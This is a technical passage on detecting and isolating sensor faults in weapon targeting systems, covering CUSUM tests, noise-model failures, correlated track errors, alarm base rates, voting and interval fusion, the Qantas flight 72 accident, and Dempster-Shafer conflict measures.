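The CUSUM finds a 3-milliradian bias about four times as fast as the simple test and raises fewer false alarms. The simple test is slightly quicker for very large errors, so engineers often run both. The chapter also describes a head start, in which the totals begin at half the threshold instead of zero. This cuts the average time to find a bias of one standard deviation from about ten comparisons to six and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent. It could suit a weapon that has just acquired a new track and has little time to check it.

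These totals rely on the sign of the difference, which works for one quantity with a steady error. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) instead add up the squared distance, so their version covers many measurements at once and doesn't assume the fault's direction. They prove that the total stays bounded under pure noise if the allowance is larger than the number of measurements. With a smaller allowance, noise alone would eventually push the total over any threshold.

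The smallest bias a test can reliably detect depends on how many comparisons it averages. For a three-sigma test on an average of *n* comparisons to catch a bias 95 per cent of the time, the bias must be at least 4.65 standard deviations of that average, or 14.1 ÷ √*n* milliradians. This comes to 14.1 milliradians for a single comparison, 2.8 for 25 and 1.4 for 100. Halving the detectable bias takes four times as long, so the time available for the engagement limits how small a bias the test can detect. An active protection system with 300 milliseconds to react would get three comparisons at this rate and could reliably detect only biases above about 8 milliradians. Leftover registration error sets another limit. If alignment is good only to 1 milliradian, a longer average will eventually detect the misalignment itself, even when nothing has changed since the engineers last checked it.

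### When the noise is not what the designer assumed

All these numbers depend on knowing the noise. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) notes that the chi-square check on a filter's errors is valid when there are no outliers and the filter's standard assumptions hold. Military targets and radars violate each of these assumptions, which include a correct model of how the object moves and errors that follow a bell curve, have the stated size and are independent from one moment to the next.

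An aircraft under attack will manoeuvre. If the filter expects straight flight and the aircraft begins a 3 g turn across the line of sight, the aircraft will be about 60 metres from its predicted position after two seconds, which is 3 milliradians at a range of 20 kilometres. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) rises although both sensors are working. Comparing the radar and infrared bearings directly helps to identify this case, because a turn moves both by the same amount. If both bearings depart from the prediction but still match each other, the motion model is more likely to be wrong than either sensor.

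Radar errors also have heavier tails than a bell curve, so very large errors are more common. In glint, echoes from different parts of an aircraft interfere, making its apparent direction wander, sometimes beyond the wingtips. In multipath, the radar receives both the direct echo and one that has bounced off the sea, which can badly distort the measured elevation of a low-flying target. Suppose one radar bearing in 20 has an error three times the usual size. The three-sigma test would then raise a false alarm about every 5.5 seconds instead of every 37. Including the bad bearings in the standard deviation raises it to 3.6 milliradians, but false alarms still occur about every 8 seconds because a wider bell curve still doesn't match the distribution of errors.

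*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports a simulation of drone tracking with mobile-phone signals. The tracking filter was overconfident, and no single setting for the measurement noise made it consistent. The paper attributes this to heavy-tailed bearing errors and to correlations between measurements that the filter did not model. It also compares the normalized innovation squared (NIS) with a similar statistic based on the drone's true position. The two departed from their expected values in opposite directions. The paper concludes that later processing steps should not use such a filter's uncertainty to match or combine reports. A weapon in combat can calculate only the NIS, because the other statistic requires the target's true position.

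Errors that persist from one measurement to the next affect averages more than single comparisons. Glint and multipath errors can persist because they depend on geometry, which may change little in a tenth of a second. If successive differences have a correlation of 0.8, 25 comparisons carry about as much information as 3.4 independent ones. A designer who assumes independence will set the alarm for the average at 1.8 milliradians and expect noise to cross it 0.27 per cent of the time, when it will actually do so about 27 per cent of the time. CUSUM tests have the same problem. Track data make it worse, because a filter carries its past errors forward. Bar-Shalom (2008), in *On the sequential track correlation algorithm in a multisensor data fusion system*, points out that a Kalman filter's innovations are independent over time but the errors in its estimates are not. A test that adds up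 differences between two tracks over several seconds therefore cannot treat each difference as independent evidence.

The stated uncertainty may be wrong. *On target track covariance consistency* (2006) notes that the covariance a tracker computes may not reflect its real errors. If rain doubles the radar's bearing error to 6 milliradians and the software still assumes 3, about 13 per cent of comparisons cross the three-sigma threshold, or more than one a second. If the software assumes 6 when the true figure is 3, a 12-milliradian gap counts as only two standard deviations.

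Engineers can check the assumed noise by averaging the NIS over a window and comparing it with an upper and a lower limit. *Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026), a study of an eel-like soft robot, interprets a high average as a sign of bias in the filter and a low one as a sign that the filter is too conservative. But Or showed that gating can also produce a low average. In one of his simulations, software adjusted its noise setting to bring the average NIS of accepted measurements back to the textbook value. The resulting setting was about 20 per cent too low, and the software then rejected more valid measurements.

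Automatically raising a sensor's assumed noise is more dangerous for fault detection than lowering it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* suggests raising it when the sensor's recent NIS is high, so that the filter gives the sensor less weight. *NDKF* (2025), which describes a filter distributed across several sensors, offers the same response as an alternative to skipping the measurement. This protects the track, but the larger assumed noise also brings the NIS back towards normal. If the weapon's alarm uses the adjusted noise, the disagreement can disappear from its data while the fault remains. The alarm should therefore use the noise measured in trials, or treat a large adjustment as a warning.

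### Tracks that share their errors

The formula √(σ₁² + σ₂²) holds only for independent errors. Two tracks of the same aircraft usually have correlated errors, even when they come from different radars on different ships. Both tracking filters are built for roughly straight flight, so when the aircraft turns left, both tracks lag to the right. This cause is called common process noise, after the random motion that each filter allows for. In *On the track-to-track correlation problem*, Bar-Shalom (1981) noted that earlier tests of whether two tracks came from the same target had assumed uncorrelated errors, and presented a test that accounted for the correlation.

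If the errors in two tracks have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between the tracks is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂. When both standard deviations are 30 metres, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 42 metres to 30. Software that ignores the correlation therefore sets its three-sigma threshold at 127 metres instead of 90. If a fault shifts one track by 120 metres, the 90-metre threshold catches it in about 84 per cent of comparisons and the 127-metre threshold in about 40 per cent.

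*Multisensor Track-to-Track Association for Tracks with Dependent Errors* (Bar-Shalom and Chen, 2006) gives the same result in matrix form. If software ignores positive correlations, it calculates too small a distance between two tracks, so the sources appear to agree better than they do. It also overstates the accuracy of the combined track. Both errors favour firing because they make the weapon's target picture look more reliable than it is.

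The size of the correlation depends on the target. It is negligible for a ballistic missile coasting above the atmosphere, according to *On BMD Target Tracking* (2014), because the missile follows a predictable path under gravity and the filters need little process noise. It may be large for a manoeuvring fighter. Communication between platforms also causes correlation. If a destroyer has already used a cruiser's track to improve its own, comparing the two tracks partly compares the cruiser's data with itself.

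Software can't always calculate the correction. *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing* (2010) gives the example of several radars whose reports go through the same approximate conversion into common coordinates. The approximation adds correlated errors to all the reports, and it may be impossible to determine the exact correlation. A method called covariance intersection can combine tracks safely without knowing the correlation. But according to *NDKF*, it doesn't reject bad data by itself, so it prevents overconfidence without showing whether one of the tracks is wrong. Comparing original measurements avoids common process noise, provided that the data link carries them.

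### How often an alarm is right

A false-alarm rate of 0.27 per cent means that 0.27 per cent of sound pictures trigger an alarm. The proportion of alarms that come from corrupted pictures also depends on how common corruption is, so it is not necessarily 99.73 per cent.

Suppose, for illustration, that the target picture is corrupted in 1 engagement in 1,000, and that the test detects 95 per cent of those cases. In 100,000 engagements, 100 pictures are corrupted and the test detects 95 of them. If the false-alarm rate is 0.27 per cent per engagement, the 99,900 sound pictures produce about 270 false alarms, so about 95 of 365 alarms, or 26 per cent, are correct. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, there are about 5,000 false alarms, and about 2 per cent of alarms are correct. If heavy jamming corrupted 1 picture in 20, about 95 per cent of alarms would be correct at the 0.27 per cent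 false-alarm rate.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) makes this calculation for software that detects computer break-ins. He assumed that 2 log entries in 100,000 belonged to an intrusion. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, even a perfect detector's alarms would be right only about two-thirds of the time. With a detection rate of 70 per cent, they would still be right 58 per cent of the time, so the false-alarm rate mattered far more than the detection rate. He expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. A crew supervising a weapon could also learn to ignore its alarms.

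The calculation requires a false-alarm rate per engagement, which is much higher than the rate per comparison. In the radar and infrared example, a ten-second engagement contains 100 comparisons. With a three-sigma threshold on each, noise raises at least one false alarm in about 24 per cent of sound engagements, and an alarm is right only about 0.4 per cent of the time. To bring the rate for the whole engagement down to 0.27 per cent, the designer would have to raise the threshold to about 4.2 standard deviations, or 12.8 milliradians, and the 12-milliradian gap that looked suspicious in a single comparison would no longer raise an alarm.

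Requiring a disagreement to persist is a better way to make alarms more credible. Suppose that corruption always takes the form of a steady 12-milliradian bias and still affects 1 picture in 1,000, and that the computer makes a single comparison. If the gap exceeds three standard deviations, the chance that the picture is corrupted is about 23 per cent. If the next comparison also exceeds the threshold, the chance rises to about 99 per cent, provided that the errors are independent. If the noise is correlated over time, the second result adds much less evidence. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* uses a persistence rule. A robot's status changes from healthy to suspect after a set number of consecutive triggers and to faulty after a larger number, and it returns to healthy only after a run of normal readings. A weapon could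 hold fire at "suspect" and resume if the readings recovered, though a fast attacker may not leave time for that.

The size of a gap between sensors also helps distinguish disagreement from noise, but only to the extent that the noise model is accurate. If radar errors follow a bell curve, noise produces a 20-milliradian gap about once in 20 billion comparisons, but if one radar bearing in 20 has triple the usual error, the rate rises to about once in 750.

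The pattern of the residuals can be more informative than the size of any one of them. A misaligned radar shifts every aircraft by the same angle, so the computer can average across targets instead of waiting for more measurements of one. With ten aircraft in view, the average of one comparison for each has a standard deviation of 0.96 milliradians, so a common bias of 3 milliradians stands out by three standard deviations in a tenth of a second. A clock error displaces each aircraft along its direction of flight in proportion to its speed, so it does not displace a hovering helicopter. Rain on a camera lens, an example in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, makes the camera fail its NIS test intermittently while the radar continues to pass. Noise seldom produces such patterns, so an alarm that fits one is more likely to be genuine than an isolated large gap on a single aircraft.

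## Finding the faulty sensor by redundancy and voting

A test can show that two sensors disagree without showing which one is wrong. Engineers call finding the disagreement "detection" and identifying the faulty sensor "isolation". Detection is enough for a weapon that only has to hold fire, but one that has to keep defending a ship also needs isolation so that it can keep using the sensors that still work.

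Suppose radar A reports an aircraft at 10.00 kilometres and radar C reports it at 10.60, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 0.05 kilometres. The difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07 kilometres, so a gap of 0.60 is 8.5 standard deviations and at least one radar almost certainly has a fault. But we can't tell which one from these two readings, because they would be the same whether C reads 0.6 kilometres too far or A reads 0.6 kilometres too short. Repeating the measurement doesn't help if the fault is steady.

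A third radar, B, reports 10.02 kilometres. Its reading differs from A's by 0.3 standard deviations and from C's by 8.2. Two of the three comparisons fail, and both involve C, so C is probably faulty. *Fault Detection and Isolation Strategy for Redundant Inertial Measurement Units* (Zanetti, Alaniz and colleagues, 2014) gives the same rule for the units that measure a spacecraft's acceleration and rotation: two units are enough to detect a failure, but it takes three to identify which one failed.

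A and B could also both be reading 0.6 kilometres short. Suppose each radar is faulty 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and a faulty reading can fall anywhere in a 2-kilometre band. Two faulty readings would then land within 0.1 kilometres of each other only about one time in ten, making the double fault roughly 1,000 times less likely than a single fault in C. This estimate doesn't apply if A and B share a clock or a mounting.

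### Parity vectors

With more sensors, comparing every pair becomes cumbersome. A parity vector combines the comparisons in one calculation. Each reading is the true range plus an error, so the true range cancels out of any combination whose coefficients add up to zero. For three readings, two such combinations are enough:

p₁ = (A − B) ÷ √2

p₂ = (A + B − 2C) ÷ √6

The divisors keep the noise in each combination at 0.05 kilometres. Without a fault, both values stay close to zero wherever the aircraft is.

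With p₁ on the horizontal axis and p₂ on the vertical, a fault of size *b* in radar A moves the point by (0.71*b*, 0.41*b*). The same fault in B moves it by (−0.71*b*, 0.41*b*), and in C by (0, −0.82*b*). These directions are 120 degrees apart. The readings 10.00, 10.02 and 10.60 give the point (−0.014, −0.482), which is within 2 degrees of the direction for a fault in C. Dividing the point's distance from the origin by 0.82 gives a fault of 0.59 kilometres, which is the gap between C and the average of A and B. The squared distance is 93 times the noise variance. Noise alone would push that ratio above 11.8 in 0.27 per cent of cases.

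With only two radars, A − C and its multiples are the only combinations that cancel the true range. An error in A changes this difference in the same way as an opposite error in C, so the software can't tell which radar is faulty.

More generally, *m* measurements of *n* unknown quantities give *m* − *n* independent checks on whether the measurements agree. Detecting a fault takes at least one check and isolating the faulty sensor takes at least two, so three sensors are not always enough for isolation. Suppose three ships each measure only the bearing of an aircraft, and the weapon needs its position on a map, which has two unknowns. The three bearing lines should cross at one point. If one bearing is wrong, they form a triangle. Each pair of lines still crosses at a corner, and there is no way to tell which corner is the true position without a bearing from a fourth ship.

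Zanetti and colleagues convert the parity vector back into one score per sensor. For three radars, C's score is (2C − A − B) ÷ √6, and the others follow the same pattern. In the example, C scores 9.6 standard deviations, A scores −5.1 and B scores −4.6. All three are beyond a three-sigma threshold because C's error affects all three scores. Software that rejected every sensor over the threshold would discard two good radars, so Zanetti and colleagues identify only the sensor with the largest score as faulty.

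The four-unit design can isolate a first failure and then a second, but it can only detect a third, because the two remaining units can only be compared with each other. It assumes that units fail one at a time. Even then, isolation is difficult if faults in two sensors would point in nearly parallel directions, because a little noise can make the wrong sensor appear faulty.

### Majorities and middle values

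A majority vote accepts the answer that more than half the sources give. It tolerates *f* bad sources if there are at least 2*f* + 1 in total, so it can tolerate one bad source out of three, or two out of five.

Suppose each of three sources independently fails 1 per cent of the time. The vote can fail only if at least two of them fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

If three sources each fail independently 1 per cent of the time, a majority vote among them fails about 0.03 per cent of the time, or once in 3,400 votes instead of once in 100. Five sources reduce the rate to about 0.001 per cent. The benefit shrinks as the sources get worse. If each fails 10 per cent of the time, a three-way vote fails 2.8 per cent of the time, and if each fails more than half the time, voting is less reliable than using a single source. If the voting software itself fails once in 1,000 votes, the total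 failure rate for three sources that each fail 1 per cent of the time is about 0.13 per cent, most of it from the software.

The calculation counts every double failure as a wrong answer, which is too pessimistic if the two sources give different wrong answers. If three classifiers return "fighter", "airliner" and "helicopter", there is no majority, and the weapon can at least detect an error. A vote is most dangerous when two sources give the same wrong answer and outvote the third.

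Exact votes don't suit measurements, because noise makes every reading different. Software can use the middle value instead, which is 10.02 kilometres in the radar example. The average is 10.21, about 0.2 kilometres too far. The middle value would still be 10.02 if C reported 1,000 kilometres. As long as fewer than half the readings are bad, the middle value can't fall outside the range of the good ones. Even if two of three readings are bad, the middle value is still the good one if one bad reading is too high and the other too low.

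Another approach looks for the group of sensors whose readings agree best. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) tests every group small enough to leave out all the sensors an attacker might control. For each group, it finds the largest gap between a member's reading and the group's average. In the radar example, that gap is 0.01 kilometres for A and B, 0.30 for A and C, and 0.29 for B and C, so the method selects A and B. The method works only if fewer than half the sensors are corrupted, because an attacker who controlled two of the three could make the false pair the most consistent.

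### Intervals

A sensor can also report an interval of possible values instead of a single number. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) assumes that a working sensor's interval always contains the true value and that at most *f* of *n* sensors are wrong. The true value must then lie in at least *n* − *f* of the intervals. His method returns the interval between the lowest and highest points that meet this condition.

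If each radar's interval extends three standard deviations either side of its reading, A's is 9.85 to 10.15, B's is 9.87 to 10.17 and C's is 10.45 to 10.75. If at most one sensor is faulty, the result is 9.87 to 10.15. C's interval lies outside that range, so C must be faulty.

Diagnosis is harder if B is less precise. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, gave a computer-checked proof that the result always contains the true value if the assumptions hold, but also showed that the result can change abruptly. Suppose B reports 9.80 to 10.40 km and the other two intervals stay the same. The result is 9.85 to 10.15 km, and C is still the faulty one. If C's interval then moves 60 metres closer, it overlaps B's. B is now compatible with both A and C, which still contradict each other, so the software can no longer tell which of the two is wrong. The result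 jumps to 9.85 to 10.40 km, widening from 300 metres to 550.

Rushby describes an alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier that avoids such jumps. When one bad sensor is allowed, its interval runs from the second-highest lower limit to the second-lowest upper limit. This gives 9.85 to 10.40 both before and after C moves. In the first case, the interval is wider than the one from Marzullo's method, which could have excluded C.

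The number of bad sensors an interval method can tolerate depends on how they fail. If the software can recognise an interval that is too wide, the method can tolerate faults in fewer than half the sensors. If a faulty sensor can report an interval of any width without being noticed, Marzullo shows that the result is sure to be as precise as some working sensor only when fewer than a third are bad. Tolerating one such fault therefore requires four sensors. If failed sensors always signal that they have failed, one working sensor is enough, however many others fail.

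In a network of ships, a faulty ship might also send different ranges to different neighbours. In *Robust distributed computing and sensing algorithm*, Brooks and Iyengar (1996) described a hybrid method for handling unreliable sensors in distributed systems. Each computer finds the regions where enough intervals overlap and averages their midpoints, giving more weight to regions that more sensors support. The method can handle faults in fewer than a third of the sensors, according to *Quantum-Enhanced Distributed Sensor Fusion* (2026).

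Getting the ships to agree on the range is a different goal from getting the range right. Computers designed only to agree could all output the same constant and ignore their sensors. Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022) prove in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* that there is a trade-off between agreement and accuracy.

| Method | Bad sources tolerated | Sources needed to tolerate one |
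|---|---|---|
| Comparing two readings | None (detection only) | – |
| Majority vote | Fewer than half | 3 |
| Middle value | Fewer than half | 3 |
| Marzullo, excessive widths recognisable | Fewer than half | 3 |
| Marzullo, any width possible | Fewer than a third | 4 |
| Brooks and Iyengar | Fewer than a third | 4 |

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the accident to false data from one of three identical units and found that the other two worked normally throughout.

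The units supplied the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, so the flight control computers push the nose down. The computers compared the angles from the three units 25 times a second. If one angle differed from the middle value by more than a threshold for over a second, the software rejected the part of the unit that supplied it for the rest of the flight.

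For most measurements, the computers then used the middle value. The angle of attack was an exception because sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage, while sensor 1 was on the left. If the aircraft slipped sideways, the two right-hand sensors could both be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. The designers therefore had the computers average sensors 1 and 2. To protect against sudden errors, the computers ignored both sensors if either differed too much from the middle value, and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

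The ATSB describes how two false spikes got through:

1. A spike from unit 1 triggered the 1.2-second hold. It ended in less than a second, so the software did not reject the unit.
2. A second spike began and was still present when the hold ended.
3. The computers then took one new average without comparing it with the middle value and without their usual limit on how fast it could change. Unit 1 reported 50.6 degrees and unit 2 reported 2.3, which gave about 26 degrees.
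4. The limit on the rate of change came back into force and now slowed the return to the correct value. The computers treated the aircraft as close to a stall and moved the elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down.

The middle of the three angles would have been close to 2.3 degrees at that moment, so one more comparison would have exposed the spike. But always using the middle value would have brought back the problem with sideways flight.

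The system also identified the wrong component as faulty. Each flight control computer had two channels that did the same calculations and checked each other. The channels sampled the data at slightly different times, so the spike briefly gave them different results. The system recorded a fault in the first computer and transferred control of the elevators to another. That computer ran the same algorithm on data from the same faulty unit, and it commanded a second, milder dive less than three minutes after the first.

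According to the ATSB, unit 1 had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. It marked the false angles as valid, and its built-in tests were not designed to detect this problem. The ATSB knew of no other dive caused by this software weakness in over 28 million flight hours. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

A weapon that ignores brief disagreements could have the same weakness. If a rule counts only uninterrupted deviations, the count restarts after each spike. Zanetti and colleagues instead count how many of the last several comparisons exceeded the threshold, so intermittent faults add up. Unit 1 on flight 72 had been producing spikes for two minutes before the first dive, and a count over a long enough period might have led the software to reject the unit in time.

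### When the sensors measure different things

The Airbus had three identical units, but a weapon's sensors usually measure different things. Suppose radar detects an echo, an infrared sensor detects a hot object, and an aircraft doesn't answer an IFF query. The first two show that something is there, and the missing reply is weak evidence about whose side it is on, so these are not three votes for "hostile".

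Only some of the weapon's sensors can therefore vote on each question. Radar and infrared can both report the bearing, so a disagreement can reveal a fault but not which sensor has it. Only the radar measures range directly, unless the weapon has a laser rangefinder or an off-board track. An IFF interrogator can get a second range by timing a reply, but the aircraft that reply are usually friendly, so the weapon has less redundancy for the aircraft it is most likely to attack.

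More elaborate voting methods don't remove this difficulty. *Masking Failures of Multidimensional Sensors* (Chew and Marzullo, 1990) extends fault-tolerant fusion to readings with several dimensions, but the sensors still have to measure the same physical quantity.

A model can sometimes make different kinds of measurements comparable. Marzullo gives the example of calculating a gas's temperature from its pressure, so that a pressure gauge can back up a thermometer. Engineers call this analytical redundancy. They used it in the 1970s on NASA's F-8, an experimental aircraft with computerised flight controls and pairs of sensors. *Dual redundant sensor FDI techniques applied to the NASA F8C DFBW aircraft* (Chow, Willsky and colleagues, 1976) describes detecting a failure by comparing the two sensors in a pair, then using other instruments to find which one had failed. For example, roll rate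 is how fast an aircraft's roll angle changes, so if two roll-rate sensors disagree, a separate instrument that measures roll angle can show which of them matches the aircraft's motion. NASA's *Reliable dual-redundant sensor failure detection and identification* reports that the technique worked in a real-time simulator and on recorded flight data to which the engineers had added sensor failures.

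A weapon can use geometry in the same way. Suppose one ship reports an aircraft 20 kilometres away and 3 degrees above the horizontal, and a second ship reports that the aircraft is 1,050 metres higher than the first ship. Ignoring the Earth's curvature, range × sin(elevation) gives a height of 1,047 metres, so the reports agree to within 3 metres.

If the infrared sensor's elevation is wrong and reads 3.6 degrees, the calculated height is 1,256 metres. If the elevation is right but the radar range is wrong and reads 24 kilometres, the result is the same, so the calculated height alone can't distinguish the two faults. But if the radar also measures elevation, the software can compare the two elevations, which disagree in the first case and agree in the second.

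| Faulty report | Calculated height matches reported height? | Infrared and radar elevations match? |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared elevation | No | No |
| Radar elevation | Yes | No |
| Radar range | No | Yes |
| Height from the other ship | No | Yes |

The last two faults produce the same pattern, so the weapon would need another measurement to tell them apart. A laser rangefinder would be enough.

In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, Chow and Willsky also describe such relationships with parity vectors, and treat choosing the relationships as a problem of limiting worst-case damage. The main difficulty is that the model can be wrong. *Application of Analytical Redundancy* (1985) describes diagnostic software that let a two-sensor system keep working after one sensor failed. The engineers had to do considerable redesign and tuning because of false alarms,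 and diagnostic errors still occurred in extreme turbulence.

This problem is harder for a weapon, because the F-8's software could use information about its own aircraft, while a weapon's software has no such information about what a target's pilot will do next. Relationships that depend only on geometry should therefore be more reliable than ones that predict the target's motion, as long as registration is good.

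### Votes that count for different amounts

Sources used to answer the same question may differ in reliability. Suppose three classifiers label an aircraft as military or civilian. One is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the other two are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a plain majority vote is wrong 4.3 per cent of the time, so the weapon would be more accurate using the best classifier alone.

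A weighted vote corrects this. If both labels are equally likely beforehand and each classifier is equally reliable on both, the right weight is the logarithm of the odds that the classifier is correct, ln((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*), where *p* is its error rate. This gives 4.6 for the good classifier and 1.4 for each of the others. The two weak classifiers have a combined weight of 2.8, so they can't outvote the good one. When both disagree with it, the good classifier is still right about 86 per cent of the time.

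The weights are accurate only if the error rates used to calculate them are accurate. If fog raises the best classifier's error rate from 1 to 30 per cent, its correct weight drops to 0.8, less than either of the others. Software that keeps the old weight will follow what is now the worst source. Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1977), in *F-8 DFBW sensor failure identification using analytic redundancy*, included a running measure of confidence in each type of redundancy. A weapon could similarly adjust its weights for weather or range, if it can measure them correctly.

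A precise sensor can still be unreliable. When software averages two measurements, it usually weights each by the inverse of its variance. If the bearing errors are 3 milliradians for the radar and 0.5 for the infrared sensor, the infrared sensor gets about 97 per cent of the weight. A fault that shifts the infrared bearing by 12 milliradians then shifts the combined bearing by 11.7. This weighting suits random noise, but it gives a fault in the more precise sensor almost full effect.

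### What a small munition cannot isolate

A small munition may have one camera to find its target, and a satellite navigation receiver and an inertial unit to find its own position. Only the camera identifies the target, so no other sensor can disagree with it about the target's identity. The munition can detect a sudden jump in the camera's measurements but may miss a steady misalignment.

Adding an infrared camera makes some faults detectable, but if the two cameras label the target differently, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. A difference in bearing could come from a fault in either camera or from a change in the alignment between them. If the munition's estimate of its own orientation is off by 1 degree, both cameras' bearings to the target are off by the same amount, so they still agree.

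If the two navigation sources drift apart, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the inertial unit is accumulating error or the satellite position is false. *Decentralized Filtering and Redundancy Management for Multisensor Navigation* proposes combining votes on raw and filtered data with the results of hardware self-tests. A self-test can break a tie if it detects a failure in one unit. But a false satellite signal needn't cause any hardware failure, and the faulty unit on flight 72 marked its false angles as valid.

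More time helps only if it brings new information. As the munition moves, its view of a fixed landmark changes, which can distinguish a position error from an orientation error. Repeated images from nearly the same angle add little, and a munition diving at a target may have only seconds left. If it still can't isolate the fault, it can't safely choose one source and continue, but it can detect that something is wrong.

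## Measuring conflict between reports of identity

To measure the conflict when two sources give an aircraft different identities, a computer needs figures for how strongly each source supports each identity and how much support the source leaves unassigned. If the computer recorded only that the labels differ, it would give a guess the same weight as a near-certain report.

### Mass functions

Evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, represents each report as a mass function. The designer lists the possible identities, here friend, hostile and neutral, and the mass function divides a total belief of 1 among sets of them. Belief in {friend} supports that identity alone. Belief in {friend, neutral} means "not hostile", with no preference between friend and neutral. Belief in the full set, {friend, hostile, neutral}, represents ignorance.

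Suppose an aircraft gives a valid IFF reply. The system assigns 0.7 to friend and 0.3 to the full set, because the reply might have come from a neighbouring aircraft. The 0.3 is not evidence that the aircraft is hostile. It means that, with a chance of 30 per cent, the reply says nothing about this aircraft at all. (A missing reply, which is weak evidence of anything, would leave almost all the belief on the full set.)

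A mass function gives a range for each identity. The lower end, called belief, is the mass on the set that contains only that identity. The upper end, called plausibility, is the total mass on all sets that include it. After the IFF reply, friend has a range of 0.7 to 1, and hostile has a range of 0 to 0.3.

An ordinary probability distribution has no separate way to represent ignorance. A source that knows nothing could give each of three identities one third, but if the designer then split "neutral" into "civilian" and "neutral military", the same source would give "hostile" only a quarter. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, likewise distinguishes an even spread, which specifies how belief divides among the identities, from mass on the full set, which leaves that division unspecified.

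### Dempster's rule and the conflict coefficient

Now suppose the aircraft turns towards the ship and descends quickly. A program that assesses flight behaviour assigns 0.6 to hostile and 0.4 to the full set. Dempster's rule combines the two reports by multiplying each mass in one by each mass in the other and assigning each product to the identities shared by the two sets those masses came from.

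| | Behaviour: hostile (0.6) | Behaviour: undecided (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| IFF: friend (0.7) | No shared identity, 0.42 | Friend, 0.28 |
| IFF: undecided (0.3) | Hostile, 0.18 | Undecided, 0.12 |

The conflict coefficient K is the total of the products with no shared identity:

K = Σ m₁(A) × m₂(B), over all pairs of sets A and B with nothing in common

Here K is 0.42. Dempster's rule discards this amount and divides the other products by 1 − K, which is 0.58, so that they add up to 1 again. This gives friend 0.48, hostile 0.31 and undecided 0.21.

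This last step, normalisation, removes the sign that the sensors disagreed. If one sensor had reported 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21 and the other had provided no information, the combined result would have been the same three numbers, but with a K of zero. The weapon's software therefore has to store K separately, because the normalised result alone doesn't show whether the sensors contradicted each other or the evidence was merely uncertain.

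A K of 0.42 is not very alarming in this case. If the masses are accurate, there was a 42 per cent chance that both reports would be conclusive, and two conclusive reports can't contradict each other. A contradiction could therefore occur in up to 58 per cent of cases. If both sources had assigned 0.99 to their answers, K would have been 0.98 and a contradiction should have occurred in at most 2 per cent of cases, so seeing one would put the stated confidence in doubt.

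### Zadeh's example

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in the 1980s, with an example about two doctors who disagree on a diagnosis. In a version with aircraft and the same numbers, one source assigns 0.99 to friend and 0.01 to neutral, and another assigns 0.99 to hostile and 0.01 to neutral. Neutral is the only identity they share, and its product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict K is therefore 0.9999, and dividing 0.0001 by 1 − K gives neutral a belief of 1, even though each source assigned it only 0.01.

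With these labels, the weapon would hold fire. But suppose one source gives 0.99 to friend, the other gives 0.99 to neutral, and both give 0.01 to hostile. The arithmetic is the same, so the combined result is that the aircraft is certainly hostile, even though both sources rated that very unlikely.

Some researchers concluded that the rule is wrong and proposed replacements. Daniel defends it in *Several Notes on Belief Combination* for cases where the sources are independent and fully reliable. One source gave no belief to any set containing hostile, and the other gave none to any set containing friend. If both exclusions are correct, only neutral remains, however unlikely it seemed beforehand.

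Another reply is that the inputs are overconfident. Few sensors provide enough evidence to rule out an identity completely. Moving just 0.01 from each source's leading identity to the full set gives a combined result of friend 0.49, hostile 0.49, neutral 0.015 and undecided 0.005. This is much more sensible, and it shows how much the original result depended on two zeros in the inputs. K is still 0.98, so the conflict remains visible.

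The third reply is that one of the sources is unreliable. Daniel agrees that the rule's result has no justification in that case, because there is no longer reason to accept both exclusions. This is the most likely explanation when a weapon's sensors conflict, because they operate in smoke and jamming and face deliberate deception. Finding out which source has failed then matters more than the combined label.

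### High K without disagreement, low K with danger

K can be high even when two reports agree. Suppose two sources each give one third to friend, one third to hostile and one third to neutral. The chance that their identities match is 3 × (1/3)², or one third, so K is 0.67. *Contradiction measures and specificity degrees of basic belief assignments* (Smarandache, Martin and Osswald, 2011) uses the term auto-conflict for the positive K that usually results from combining a report with a copy of itself. A third identical report raises K to 0.89 and a fourth to 0.96. A weapon with more sensors will therefore tend to have a higher K even if all the sensors agree.

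Two sources that both assign 0.7 to friend and 0.3 to hostile produce a K of 0.42, the same as the contradiction between IFF and flight behaviour. One way to tell the cases apart is to combine each report with itself and measure the resulting conflict, called auto-conflict. The IFF report has none, because friend and the full set overlap, and neither does the behaviour report, so their K of 0.42 comes entirely from the contradiction between them. Each of the two identical reports has an auto-conflict of 0.42.

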